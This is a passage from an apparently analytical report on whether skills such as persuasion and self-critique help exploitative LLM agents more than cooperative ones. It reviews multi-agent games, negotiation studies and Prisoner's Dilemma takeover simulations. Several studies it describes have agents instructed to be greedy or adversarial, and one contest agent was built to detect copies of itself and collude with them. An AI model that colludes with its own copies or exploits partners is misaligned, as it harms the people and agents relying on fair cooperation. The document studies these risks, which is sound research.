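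Some teams designed their agents around the two modes. One team built its agent to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them. Another team's agent looked for fellow "colluders" and changed its strategy when it found none. These agents finished only 20th and 23rd, but they show how an agent could score well in resident mode by cooperating only with its own copies.

### Persuasion and the top agents

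The organisers assigned the tags before the contest began, so the results could not influence the tagging. Smith and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how each tag affected scores. Five of the eight tags (persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination) each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The authors take this as a sign that the scenarios test the intended capabilities. The evidence is fairly weak, because 14 scenarios can't easily separate the effects of eight overlapping tags, and a scenario may be hard for reasons that no tag describes.

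A second analysis used a statistical model to estimate each agent's abilities from its pattern of scores. An agent that does well where persuasion is needed, but no better than others elsewhere, gets a high estimate for persuasion. The top agents differed from the baseline mainly in their estimated persuasion ability. The lowest-scoring agents stood out as weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

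The finding about persuasion is a useful lead, but nobody tested it by adding a persuasion component to an agent or removing one. The organisers also tagged four of the five environments for persuasion, all except Haggling, so an agent that was good at everything but haggling could look like a good persuader.

Smith and colleagues caution that participants may have overfitted their agents, adapting them too closely to the examples used in development. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase than in the evaluation. The low average may therefore reflect overfitting rather than a limit on how well language models can cooperate. Gemma 2 also sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, and stronger models have long since surpassed it. The score of 0.426 describes how those scaffolds performed on that model and is weak evidence about current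 agents.

The contest had no exploiter arm, which is the more serious problem for measuring differential benefit. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains. All the background agents in the development phase were cooperation-oriented, and only some evaluation scenarios included non-cooperative ones. Those scenarios tested whether a submitted agent could protect itself, but not how much its scaffold would help an exploiter.

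The organisers defined persuasion as convincing others through reasoned dialogue "while maintaining cooperative intent". But a planning step that helps a village elder win support for an alliance might help a swindler as much or more.

### Putting an exploiter into a group

A few studies have put greedy or hostile agents into groups of language-model agents. The GovSim experiment by Piatti and colleagues, in which a profit-maximising newcomer joins four established agents, is a resident-mode test with one exploiter. Besides shortening the average survival of the resource, the newcomer changed these results:

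| | Without newcomer | With newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs that lasted all 12 months** | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| **Average amount collected per agent** | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| **Equality (100 = all agents collect the same)** | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| **Catches above the sustainable limit** | 10.8% | 15.7% |

Each survival rate comes from 15 runs, so the number of surviving groups fell from eight to five when the newcomer joined, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop in the amount collected is more striking, but the total doesn't show who collected less. The drop in equality doesn't prove that the newcomer collected more than the others, because it missed the first three months and would have collected less than them even if everyone had behaved the same way afterwards.

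Unlike the other agents, the newcomer was greedy and hadn't seen the group settle on its rules. A control run with a newcomer that wasn't greedy would show how much of the damage came from greed and how much from ignorance.

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) puts exploiters into a negotiation. Six parties bargain over five issues in a project, such as an airport. A deal needs the support of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and its funder, and about 55 of the 720 possible deals are acceptable to enough parties. In the basic game, all the agents try to compromise. In a greedy version, one or more agents try to get as much as possible for themselves while still reaching a deal. In an adversarial version, one agent scores highest if the talks fail, and its instructions suggest isolating another party.

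Abdelnabi and colleagues report that greedy agents could change how the compromising agents behaved, sometimes persuading them to accept deals that gave the greedy agent more. A hostile agent could also build a coalition against its target. These results suggest that exploiters can use negotiation skills against cooperative partners, but they don't show how much any particular skill contributes.

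The same study tested one such skill by removing the instruction to infer what the other parties wanted. In one version of the prompt for GPT-4 agents, this lowered the rate of successful deals from 81% to 60%. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o mini and found a drop from 80% to 70%. The difference was one game in ten, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the original result. Both comparisons measured whether the group reached a deal, whereas a test of differential benefit would remove the instruction from one compromising agent, then from one greedy agent, and record that agent's score each time.

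Such a test would also have to control for each agent's role. García and colleagues note that only the project's proposer can make the final offer, and that the others automatically accept any deal above their minimum. A greedy proposer can set the terms itself, while a greedy agent in any other role has to persuade the proposer. In many of the paper's scenarios, a proposer that never communicated with the other parties reached deals about as often as a full group did, so success in this game doesn't always mean that the agents communicated well.

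*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies unequal power in a simulation of a shared resource. One agent has a formal right to take everything that remains, whereas GovSim gives every agent the same rights. That agent can exploit the others without persuading or deceiving anyone, so a social skill may be worth less to a powerful exploiter than to one that needs its partners' consent.

### A proposal for the missing arm

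The contest tested scaffolds without giving them to exploiters, and the studies of greedy agents added exploiters but didn't vary their skills. The design proposed below would combine the two approaches.

1. Take one current model and a scaffold from the contest. Make one version that plans how to persuade the other agents before it speaks, and a control version that uses the extra call to restate the rules.
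2. Run each version with instructions to cooperate conditionally and with instructions to exploit, which gives the four agents of the basic design.
3. Adapt the five environments so that exploiting a partner can pay. In Haggling, for example, a seller might know about a defect that the buyer can't see. If only cooperation paid, an exploiter that followed its instructions would do badly with or without the skill.
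4. Run each agent alone in visitor mode with three background populations: exploiters, conditional cooperators and unconditional cooperators. Use the same background agents for all four focal agents, and check beforehand that the exploiters really do exploit.
5. Record the payoffs of the focal agent and its partners in their original units, and calculate the differential benefit separately for each background population and environment.

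With 20 runs in each environment, every focal agent would play 100 games against each background population, and the whole experiment would take 1,200 games. If scores on the 0-to-1 scale have a standard deviation of 0.25 across games, the differential benefit for each background population would have a standard error of about 0.05. The experiment could detect a difference of 0.15 fairly reliably, but would often miss one of 0.05.

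Resident mode would be a useful second step. The tester could add three exploiters to a group of nine cooperators and compare groups in which nobody has the persuasion step, only the cooperators have it, only the exploiters have it, or everyone does. The cooperators should earn more when everyone has the step than when nobody does if persuasion mainly helps them talk the exploiters into restraint, and less if it mainly helps the exploiters talk them into giving way.

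## What happened when cooperative and aggressive AI agents were allowed to revise their strategies?

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, came closest to testing all four conditions of the basic design. They had language models write cooperative and aggressive strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without a step in which the model criticised and rewrote its own strategy. Self-revision raised the aggressive agents' average payoff by more than the cooperative agents', and a later researcher found the same in eight newer models. But much of the aggressive agents' gain came from cooperating more, so the result is weak evidence that self-revision helps agents exploit others.

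### How the models wrote and revised their strategies

Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time, each write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain English. ChatGPT-4o then turned all of them into short programs. The researchers chose this method because earlier work had found that language models picking one move at a time missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves.

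The models revised their strategies using a prompting technique called Self-Refine. After writing a strategy, the model lists criticisms of it and rewrites it with those criticisms in mind. It does this before any match, without having seen an opponent. The finished program can respond to an opponent's moves, but the program itself never changes.

All 75 strategies from one model and prompt played each other in 1,000-round matches with the usual payoffs, and each tournament ran 20 times. Without self-revision, the cooperative and neutral strategies behaved much like tit-for-tat and cooperated with each other in almost every round. The aggressive strategies usually opened by defecting. Against cooperative opponents, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated on 26% of their moves and Claude's on 15%.

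This table shows the average points per round without and with self-revision. The last column gives the three kinds of opponent equal weight:

| | against aggressive | against cooperative | against neutral | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-4o, aggressive** | 1.81 → 2.20 | 2.09 → 2.57 | 2.26 → 2.63 | 2.05 → 2.47 |
| **ChatGPT-4o, cooperative** | 1.55 → 2.53 | 3.00 → 2.99 | 2.99 → 2.99 | 2.51 → 2.84 |
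| **ChatGPT-4o, neutral** | 1.55 → 2.55 | 2.99 → 2.97 | 2.99 → 2.97 | 2.51 → 2.83 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aggressive** | 1.56 → 1.87 | 1.42 → 2.18 | 1.44 → 2.04 | 1.47 → 2.03 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperative** | 1.41 → 2.10 | 2.99 → 2.86 | 2.98 → 2.67 | 2.46 → 2.54 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neutral** | 1.47 → 2.01 | 2.98 → 2.69 | 2.98 → 2.50 | 2.48 → 2.40 |

ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies gained 0.41 points a round on average and its cooperative ones gained 0.32, so the differential benefit was −0.09. Claude's aggressive strategies gained 0.56 and its cooperative ones 0.08, for a differential benefit of −0.47.

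Willis and colleagues concluded that self-revision improved aggressive strategies without significantly affecting the others, and that this could be dangerous because it makes aggression more viable. The table doesn't fit that description well. ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies gained almost one point per round against aggressive opponents, more than the aggressive strategies gained against anyone. Claude's cooperative and neutral strategies did worse with each other after self-revision.

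### Eight newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran the same test on GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper summarises each model's results with an Index of Differential Capabilities, which is the average payoff of the aggressive strategies divided by the average payoff of the cooperative ones, again with equal weight on the three kinds of opponent. An index of 1 means both earn the same, and an index below 1 means the cooperative strategies earn more. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) then tested four Chinese models.

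The next table covers all ten models. The gains, and the index for the two oldest models, follow from the published payoff tables:

| Model | Index without → with self-revision | Aggressive gain | Cooperative gain | Differential benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.817 → 0.870 | 0.41 | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.599 → 0.798 | 0.56 | 0.08 | −0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.605 → 0.913 | 1.06 | 0.28 | −0.78 |
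| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.514 → 0.816 | 0.69 | −0.05 | −0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.809 → 0.925 | 0.07 | −0.28 | −0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.454 → 0.577 | 0.19 | −0.16 | −0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.726 → 0.795 | 0.23 | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.430 → 0.818 | 1.22 | 0.38 | −0.84 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.614 → 0.771 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.40 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.704 → 0.848 | 0.16 | −0.25 | −0.41 |

The index rose and the differential benefit was negative in all ten models, the most consistent finding so far about any capability in this field. After self-revision, aggressive strategies still earned less than cooperative ones in every model.

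A rising index can mislead, because it also rises when cooperative strategies get worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the highest index, 0.925, although its aggressive strategies gained only 0.07 points a round. Most of the change came from its cooperative strategies, which lost 0.28 points a round. In four of the ten models, cooperative strategies had a lower average payoff after revision, so self-revision did not simply make all agents more skilled and help aggressive ones more.

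Both follow-up papers are single-author preprints, and the first gives inconsistent counts of its simulations. It reports 500 Moran runs in each of 48 conditions, or 24,000 in total, but its conclusion gives a total of 4,800, or 100 per condition. This affects the precision of the population results below but not the payoffs. That paper's first version also used incomplete sets of strategies, including only 7 of the 75 self-revised strategies for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar corrected this in the second version, the source of the figures here, and the main conclusions did not change.

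Coding ability could also have affected the first follow-up, because each company's own model turned its strategies into programs. For the Chinese models, Zúñiga Bolívar had GPT-5.4 Mini write all the programs. As a check, DeepSeek V4 rewrote a random tenth of them, and the share of simulations won by aggressive agents changed by no more than 4 percentage points.

### How often aggressive agents took over

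All three studies also ran Moran processes with 12 agents, in which successful agents multiply until one attitude has taken over. Each agent kept the same attitude but drew a new strategy with that attitude for each match. Some runs began with four agents of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. If attitude had no effect on success, aggressive agents would take over in 33% of the first set of runs and 67% of the second.

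The noisy conditions used 10% noise. The table gives the percentage of runs that aggressive agents took over, without and with self-revision:

| Model | Equal start | Aggressive majority | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 → 19 | 66 → 49 | 16 → 28 | 59 → 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 → 16 | 36 → 50 | 15 → 37 | 41 → 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 23 | 12 → 59 | 24 → 29 | 60 → 62 |
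| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 → 21 | 24 → 56 | 20 → 36 | 61 → 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 → 27 | 36 → 62 | 31 → 32 | 63 → 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 → 4 | 22 → 28 | 14 → 25 | 52 → 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 → 16 | 37 → 44 | 42 → 38 | 75 → 74 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 → 12 | 19 → 43 | 44 → 29 | 77 → 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 → 13 | 17 → 38 | 28 → 25 | 59 → 55 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 → 23 | 45 → 55 | 35 → 35 | 72 → 66 |
| **Neutral value** | 33 | 67 | 33 | 67 |

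Without noise, self-revision increased aggressive takeovers in 19 of the 20 comparisons. But no figure in the two noiseless columns exceeds its neutral value, so selection still worked against aggressive agents, though less strongly. When aggressive and cooperative agents earn similar amounts, selection has little effect and takeovers depend more on chance. This probably explains much of the rise for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 59%.

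Self-revision also makes an aggressive takeover less harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents earned 1.00 point a round against each other before revising, the same as constant defectors, and 2.43 after revising.

The only decrease was in ChatGPT-4o's rate of aggressive takeover, which fell from 66% to 49% when aggressive agents began in the majority. Before self-revision, aggression was the best response to aggression, earning 1.81 points compared with 1.55 for cooperation. The two kinds of agent started these simulations with equal expected payoffs of about 1.94 points a round, which explains why the takeover rate was close to the neutral value. After self-revision, the starting expected payoffs were 2.35 points for aggressive agents and 2.66 for cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues warn that self-revised ChatGPT-4o carried a significant risk of aggressive takeover from this starting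 point, but their results show that the risk was greater without self-revision.

Self-revision also affected welfare differently in the two oldest models. One can estimate the average payoff in the final populations by taking the payoff each attitude earns against itself and weighting it by how often that attitude took over. In the noiseless runs that began with an aggressive majority, self-revision raised the estimated average from 2.23 to 2.60 points a round for ChatGPT-4o and lowered it from 2.47 to 2.26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's average fell partly because aggressive takeovers became more common and partly because its neutral agents cooperated less with each other.

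The index and the simulation results conflicted for GPT-5.4 Mini. Its index rose, but cooperative takeovers also rose, from 53% to 70%, in the noiseless runs with an equal start, while neutral agents took over less often. Self-revision may have hurt neutral strategies even more than cooperative ones, but the paper's payoff table leaves them out.

### The effect of noise

Noise generally made aggressive takeovers more common. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise disguises aggression, because a sudden defection may be an accident, which makes retaliation harder to justify.

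Self-revision had a much less consistent effect with noise than without it. Aggressive takeovers rose in all 12 comparisons for the six American models, though sometimes by only 1 or 2 percentage points, and in none of the eight comparisons for the Chinese models. For Qwen3-Max, they fell from 44% to 29% with an equal start and from 77% to 58% with an aggressive majority. With 500 runs per condition, drops that large are very unlikely to come from random variation between simulation runs.

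These results could still come from luck in how the strategies were written. Each result depends on one set of 25 strategies per attitude, and running more simulations with the same set can't show how another set would have done. For example, before self-revision, all 25 of Qwen3-Max's noiseless strategies within each attitude had the same cooperation rate, so each set was hardly more varied than a single strategy.

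### Gaining by cooperating more

The payoffs show that Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies became much more cooperative after self-revision. Two players earn a combined 6 points in a round when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does. After revision, the aggressive and cooperative strategies averaged a combined 5.59 points per round against each other, which requires both to have cooperated in at least 59% of rounds. Since the two sides earned almost the same, each must have cooperated on at least 79% of its moves. The aggressive strategies had cooperated on 30% of their moves before revision.

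The same calculation for ChatGPT-4o gives at least 54%, up from 26%. Self-revision cut its aggressive strategies' lead over their cooperative partners from 0.54 points a round to 0.04. The aggressive strategies still earned more than before revision, because the pair earned more overall. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, a short conference version of the first study, also attribute the improvement to the aggressive strategies cooperating more.

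Qwen3-Max's results resemble the earlier example of the exploiter that learns to recognise tit-for-tat players. Before self-revision, its aggressive strategies earned 1.004 points a round against cooperative ones, exactly what a constant defector earns against tit-for-tat over 1,000 rounds. After self-revision, they earned 2.42, and the cooperative strategies' score rose from 1.00 to 2.19.

### Was the disposition still the same?

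The studies did not hold the agents' dispositions fixed. A model's criticism of an aggressive strategy may target the aggression itself, and the rewritten strategy may then be labelled aggressive without behaving aggressively. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap between the average cooperation rates of the cooperative and aggressive strategies fell from 0.56 to 0.16. The gap shrank in all eight newer models, and the two with the largest drops, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-Max, also had the largest gains for aggressive strategies.

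The gap could have narrowed without any change in the strategies' aims, since a shrewder exploiter would also cooperate more with partners that retaliate. The cooperative strategies provide better evidence that self-revision made the cooperative and aggressive attitudes less distinct. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1, the payoff when cooperative strategies played each other fell from 3.00 to 2.69, so they had begun to defect on each other, leaving both worse off. Greater skill would be unlikely to cause this.

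Reconsidering a decision can also make a model less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o in a single-round, four-player public goods game. The model cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly, and asking it to reassess its first decision reduced its likelihood of cooperating by 57.7%. A selfish player does better by defecting in a single round, but by cooperating in a 1,000-round match against partners that retaliate. Perhaps self-revision moves a model towards whatever benefits it in the game it is playing. That would explain this result and the behaviour of the aggressive strategies, but not the losses of the cooperative strategies in Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1.

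Agents can keep their aims when they revise their strategies, though. In the open-source games, where agents rewrote their programs after every meta-round, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints. Cooperative agents relied heavily on countermeasures and imitated their opponents more than the other types did. But every agent in that study could revise its program, so the study doesn't show which types gained from being able to revise.

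### The ceiling on cooperators' gains

The cooperative strategies had less room to improve. A player that never exploits anyone can average at most 3 points a round. The cooperative strategies already earned about that much when playing each other or neutral strategies, so they could gain only against aggressive opponents.

One way to allow for this is to compare how much of the shortfall from 3 points each side made up. ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies began 0.49 points short and made up about two thirds of the gap. Its aggressive strategies began 0.95 points short and made up less than half, so by this measure self-revision helped the cooperative strategies more. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, both sides made up about three quarters. This comparison favors cooperators, because an agent that exploits its partners can score more than 3 points.

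The ceiling can't be the whole explanation. With 10% noise, two players that always try to cooperate earn 2.89 points each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned only 2.07 against each other in the noisy games, so they had room to improve, but they earned 2.05 after self-revision. Its aggressive strategies gained an average of 0.51 points across the three kinds of opponent, while its cooperative ones gained 0.17. Learning to forgive accidental defections would have helped the cooperative strategies most, but the model's self-criticism did not produce that skill.

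### Whose revision caused the gain?

The tournaments measured the effect of every agent revising its strategy, since self-revised strategies played only other self-revised strategies. When a cooperative strategy earned more from an aggressive opponent, the cause might have been its own revision, the opponent's, or both. The opponent's revision was probably important, because the aggressive strategies had become much more cooperative.

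In one smaller test that came closer to unilateral adoption, Willis and colleagues entered ChatGPT-4o's three kinds of agent in a tournament with 11 well-known human-written strategies that had not been revised. The aggressive agents did poorly without self-revision and markedly better with it, so their gain did not depend entirely on meeting revised opponents.

The critique itself may not be responsible either. In a third condition, the researchers described the dilemma as a real-world situation, such as a negotiation over trade rules, and the model then adapted its strategy to the game. This condition included no self-criticism, yet it raised the average payoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies by 0.55 points, almost exactly as much as self-revision did. In four of the ten models, it raised the index by more than self-revision did. The extra step or the change of wording might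 explain part of the effect, so a control should ask the model for a second draft without criticism.

Willis and colleagues have not followed up on the self-revision result. Their 2026 simulation of 512 users had no self-critique step, and they list revising strategies during play as future work.

The strategies from all three studies are public, so anyone could separate these effects with little extra work. A tester could enter a model's original and self-revised strategies in one tournament and count only their scores against the originals, to measure what revision gains an agent whose opponents don't revise. If ChatGPT-4o's revised cooperative strategies still earned about 1.55 points a round against the original aggressive ones, then their whole gain in the published table came from their opponents' revision. The tester could also add an unconditional cooperator, as in the earlier check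 on disposition, to see whether the revised aggressive strategies still exploit a partner that never retaliates.

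## How far does the answer depend on the population assumed?

The average gains in the previous section weight aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents equally. Real populations may not have that mix, and for some models a different mix reverses the result.

### Reweighting the self-revision results

The payoff tables in Willis and colleagues' paper and in Zúñiga Bolívar's give the scores of aggressive and cooperative agents against each kind of opponent, so anyone can recalculate the differential benefit for another population. Neither paper does this. The calculations below are original to this report and start with the tables for games without noise.

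Against aggressive opponents, self-revision raised the score of ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies by 0.98 points a round and that of its aggressive strategies by 0.39, a differential benefit of 0.59. Against cooperative opponents, the cooperative strategies lost 0.01 points and the aggressive ones gained 0.48, a differential benefit of −0.49. If a share *p* of the opponents is aggressive and the rest are cooperative, then

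*D* = 0.59*p* − 0.49(1 − *p*)

which is zero at *p* = 0.49/1.08, or about 0.45. A tester who assumed 40% aggressive opponents would find that self-revision helps aggressive agents slightly more (*D* = −0.06). One who assumed 50% would find that it helps cooperative agents slightly more (*D* = 0.05).

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the formula is 0.38*p* − 0.89(1 − *p*), and the sign changes at 0.70. This table gives the results for six models. The last column assumes that all opponents are either aggressive or cooperative:

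| Model | *D* against aggressive | *D* against cooperative | *D* against neutral | *D* is positive when the aggressive share is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.59 | −0.49 | −0.37 | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 | −0.89 | −0.91 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.22 | −0.50 | −0.77 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.02 | −1.05 | −1.14 | never |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.41 | never |
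| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.55 | −0.91 | −0.89 | never |

For three of the six models, the answer depends on the population. Adding neutral opponents changes little. If the non-aggressive share is split equally between cooperative and neutral opponents, the sign changes at 42% for ChatGPT-4o, 70% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 74% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

In every model, *D* is higher against aggressive opponents than against the other two kinds. This is largely because cooperative strategies already scored near the ceiling with partners that cooperated, so they had little left to gain. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, *D* stays negative even in a wholly aggressive population because its aggressive strategies largely stopped defecting against each other and so gained more than its cooperative strategies did against the same opponents.

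The published tables give no margins of error, so the crossing points are approximate. If both of ChatGPT-4o's values were too high or too low by 0.1, the crossing point would be 55% or 36% instead of 45%. The true value for Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed as −0.02, could easily be slightly positive, but this would hardly matter, because at +0.02 the sign would change only when 98% of opponents were aggressive.

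These figures still apply to a population in which every agent revises. If the cooperative strategies gained so much against aggressive opponents mostly because those opponents revised too, the positive values in the table could shrink or disappear for an agent that revises alone.

### Noise and wording

Willis and colleagues also published payoffs for games with 10% noise. In these games, ChatGPT-4o's differential benefit is 0.02 against aggressive opponents, −0.31 against cooperative ones and −0.29 against neutral ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is 0.01, −0.59 and −0.45. In a mix of aggressive and cooperative opponents, the crossing points move to about 94% and 98% aggressive, so self-revision favours aggressive agents in nearly every such mix. The 45% crossing point found in noiseless games is therefore not reliable for settings where agents sometimes make mistakes.

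One might expect hostile populations always to be the ones where a new skill favours cooperators, as they were for ChatGPT-4o. The third prompting condition is a counterexample. In it, the model first planned for a real-world situation and then adapted its plan to the game. Compared with the basic prompt, it produced these differential benefits in noiseless games:

| Model | *D* against aggressive | *D* against cooperative | *D* against neutral | *D* is positive when the aggressive share is |
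|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.69 | −0.38 | −0.19 | above 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.71 | 0.41 | 0.29 | below 37% |

When 30% of opponents were aggressive and 70% were cooperative, changing the prompt favoured aggressive agents in ChatGPT-4o and cooperative agents in Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 50% of each, the effect reversed in both models.

*D* can be positive even when the cooperative agents' payoff falls. For Gemini 3.1 Pro against cooperative opponents, their payoff fell by 0.02 points a round, and *D* was positive only because the aggressive agents' payoff fell by more, 0.43 points. A report of *D* should therefore always include the two gains used to calculate it.

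### Comparison with the simulations

The Moran simulations test whether these signs matter once populations change. For each starting mix, the next table shows *D* with neutral opponents included and the percentage-point change in aggressive takeovers after self-revision. All the games were noiseless.

| Model | Equal start: *D* | Equal start: change in takeovers | Aggressive majority: *D* | Aggressive majority: change in takeovers |
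|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | −0.09 | +5 | 0.25 | −17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.47 | +12 | −0.05 | +14 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.35 | +2 | −0.07 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.74 | +19 | −0.38 | +32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.35 | +13 | −0.33 | +26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.78 | +21 | −0.67 | +47 |

*D* is positive in only one of the 12 cases, ChatGPT-4o with an aggressive majority. Aggressive takeovers fell in that case (from 66% to 49%) and rose in the other eleven. Among the runs that began with an aggressive majority, the three models with the most negative *D* also had the three largest increases in takeovers, in the same order.

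This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same programs produced both the payoffs and the simulations. It does show that a differential benefit calculated for the starting mix can indicate whether takeovers will rise or fall. The size of the change also depends on how much the two kinds of agent differed in earnings without revision. When both kinds start in equal numbers, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same *D*, but takeovers rose by only 2 points for GPT-5.4 Mini, whose aggressive agents earned so little that they rarely won with or without revision.

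Several of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations per condition, so the difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 5 to 7 points in the middle of the scale. ChatGPT-4o's rise of 5 points from an equal start is no larger than this standard error. Its fall of 17 points is about two and a half standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the fall is real. The three published percentages for the condition with 66% aggressive takeovers add up to 102, so at least one is slightly wrong, but a 2-point error could not account for the fall. Zúñiga Bolívar ran 500 simulations per condition, but GPT-5.4 Mini's increases of 2 and 6 points are only about two standard errors from zero.

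Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an aggressive majority is also a borderline case. An agent never plays itself, and allowing for this changes *D* from −0.05 to −0.01. Takeovers still rose, partly because the Moran process depends on payoff ratios. Cooperative agents began about 0.3 points ahead both with and without revision, but the same lead is proportionally smaller when everyone's payoff is higher.

### When is the sign safe?

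The formula for two kinds of opponent extends to any number. Let *D*<sub>j</sub> be the differential benefit against opponents of type *j* alone, and let *p*<sub>j</sub> be that type's share of the population. If each agent's payoff is an average over separate two-player matches, then

*D* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*D*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>*D*<sub>n</sub>

so *D* is linear in the mix. It is a weighted average, and it can never be higher than the highest *D*<sub>j</sub> or lower than the lowest. If every *D*<sub>j</sub> has the same sign, *D* has that sign in every possible mix of those types. If two of them have opposite signs, some mix will give either answer.

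A tester can apply this rule without knowing the real population. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, noiseless self-revision helped aggressive agents more against all three kinds of opponent, so no mix of those opponents can reverse the result. For ChatGPT-4o, the tester has to estimate the mix or report the crossing point. The ability to recognise a partner's strategy also fails the test, since its differential benefit was 1 against constant defectors and −16 against tit-for-tat players.

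The rule no longer applies when payoffs depend on a whole group at once. Suppose four players avoid a disaster only if at least two of them contribute. A cooperator that normally holds back acquires the ability to predict the other three players' choices, at a cost of 0.5 points a game, and contributes when its contribution will be decisive. Doing so is worth 3 points to it after paying for the contribution. An exploiter never contributes, so it makes no use of the skill and pays nothing for it. The cooperator's contribution is decisive when exactly one of the other three contributes. If each does so with probability *x*, then

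*D* = 9*x*(1 − *x*)² − 0.5

*D* is −0.5 when nobody else contributes and when everybody else does. It is positive when between about 6% and 72% of the population contributes, and it peaks at 0.83 when one third does. A tester who tried only the two uniform populations would conclude that the skill never helps cooperators. Group games therefore need tests at several intermediate mixes. They also need tests at several group sizes, because group size strongly affected the simulations of users choosing agents. Games in which agents can refuse partners need the same tests, because the mix of partners they end up with no longer matches the population's.

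Even in two-player games, the rule covers only the types included in the test. The "Aggressive" results in the tables above are averages over 25 programs, and Willis and colleagues note that individual programs with the same attitude can differ considerably in performance. A different selection of aggressive programs would have its own *D*<sub>j</sub>, possibly with a different sign.

### Which strategies are allowed?

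Research on punishment shows how much can depend on which strategies a modeller includes. The standard example is a public goods game that players may decline to join. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) used this game to explain how costly punishment could get started. A later review, *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025), compared versions of the game that differ only in the strategies they include.

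The original version has four types of player. Cooperators contribute, defectors join without contributing, punishers contribute and pay to fine defectors, and loners stay out for a small guaranteed payoff. In the comparison, groups have five members, a contribution costs 1 point and the pot triples. Loners get 1 point, and a fine costs both the punisher and its target 1 point.

If everyone joins and defects, each player gets nothing, so loners do better and spread. Once nearly everyone is a loner, two contributors who meet make 2 points each, so contributing can spread. Punishers then make defection unprofitable. In a group of four punishers and one defector who all share the pot, fines leave each punisher with 0.4 points instead of 1.4, and the defector with −1.6 instead of 2.4. The population still moves in cycles, but in the long run punishers are the most common type and cooperation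 is high.

In this version, however, the modeller lets only cooperators punish, and they can punish only defectors. Experiments have also found antisocial punishment, in which non-cooperators punish cooperators. If players can contribute, defect or stay out, and can decide separately whether to punish each of those three choices, there are 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies. Rand and Nowak (2011) studied this full set in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* and found that cooperation collapsed.

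García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, then changed one assumption, so that loners could no longer punish or be punished. This left nine strategies, and the original prediction held again. Defectors could still punish cooperators, so the collapse depended on antisocial punishment extending to loners, not just on its presence in the model.

The payoffs above suggest one reason. Two contributors in a group with three loners earn 2 points each, which is how cooperation starts. If each loner fines both of them, the contributors end with −1 each, less than the 1 point they would have earned by staying out.

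| Strategies in the model | Who can punish whom | Cooperation in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cooperators can punish defectors | High |
| 9 | Contributors and defectors can punish each other and their own kind | High |
| 24 | Anyone can punish anyone | Collapses |

García and Traulsen argue that the choice among these sets should depend on the situation being modelled. In a group hunt, for example, people who stayed at home could not see who had done their share, so it makes sense to assume they cannot punish. For a group of AI agents, the choice would likewise depend on whether an agent outside a joint project can observe and penalise its members.

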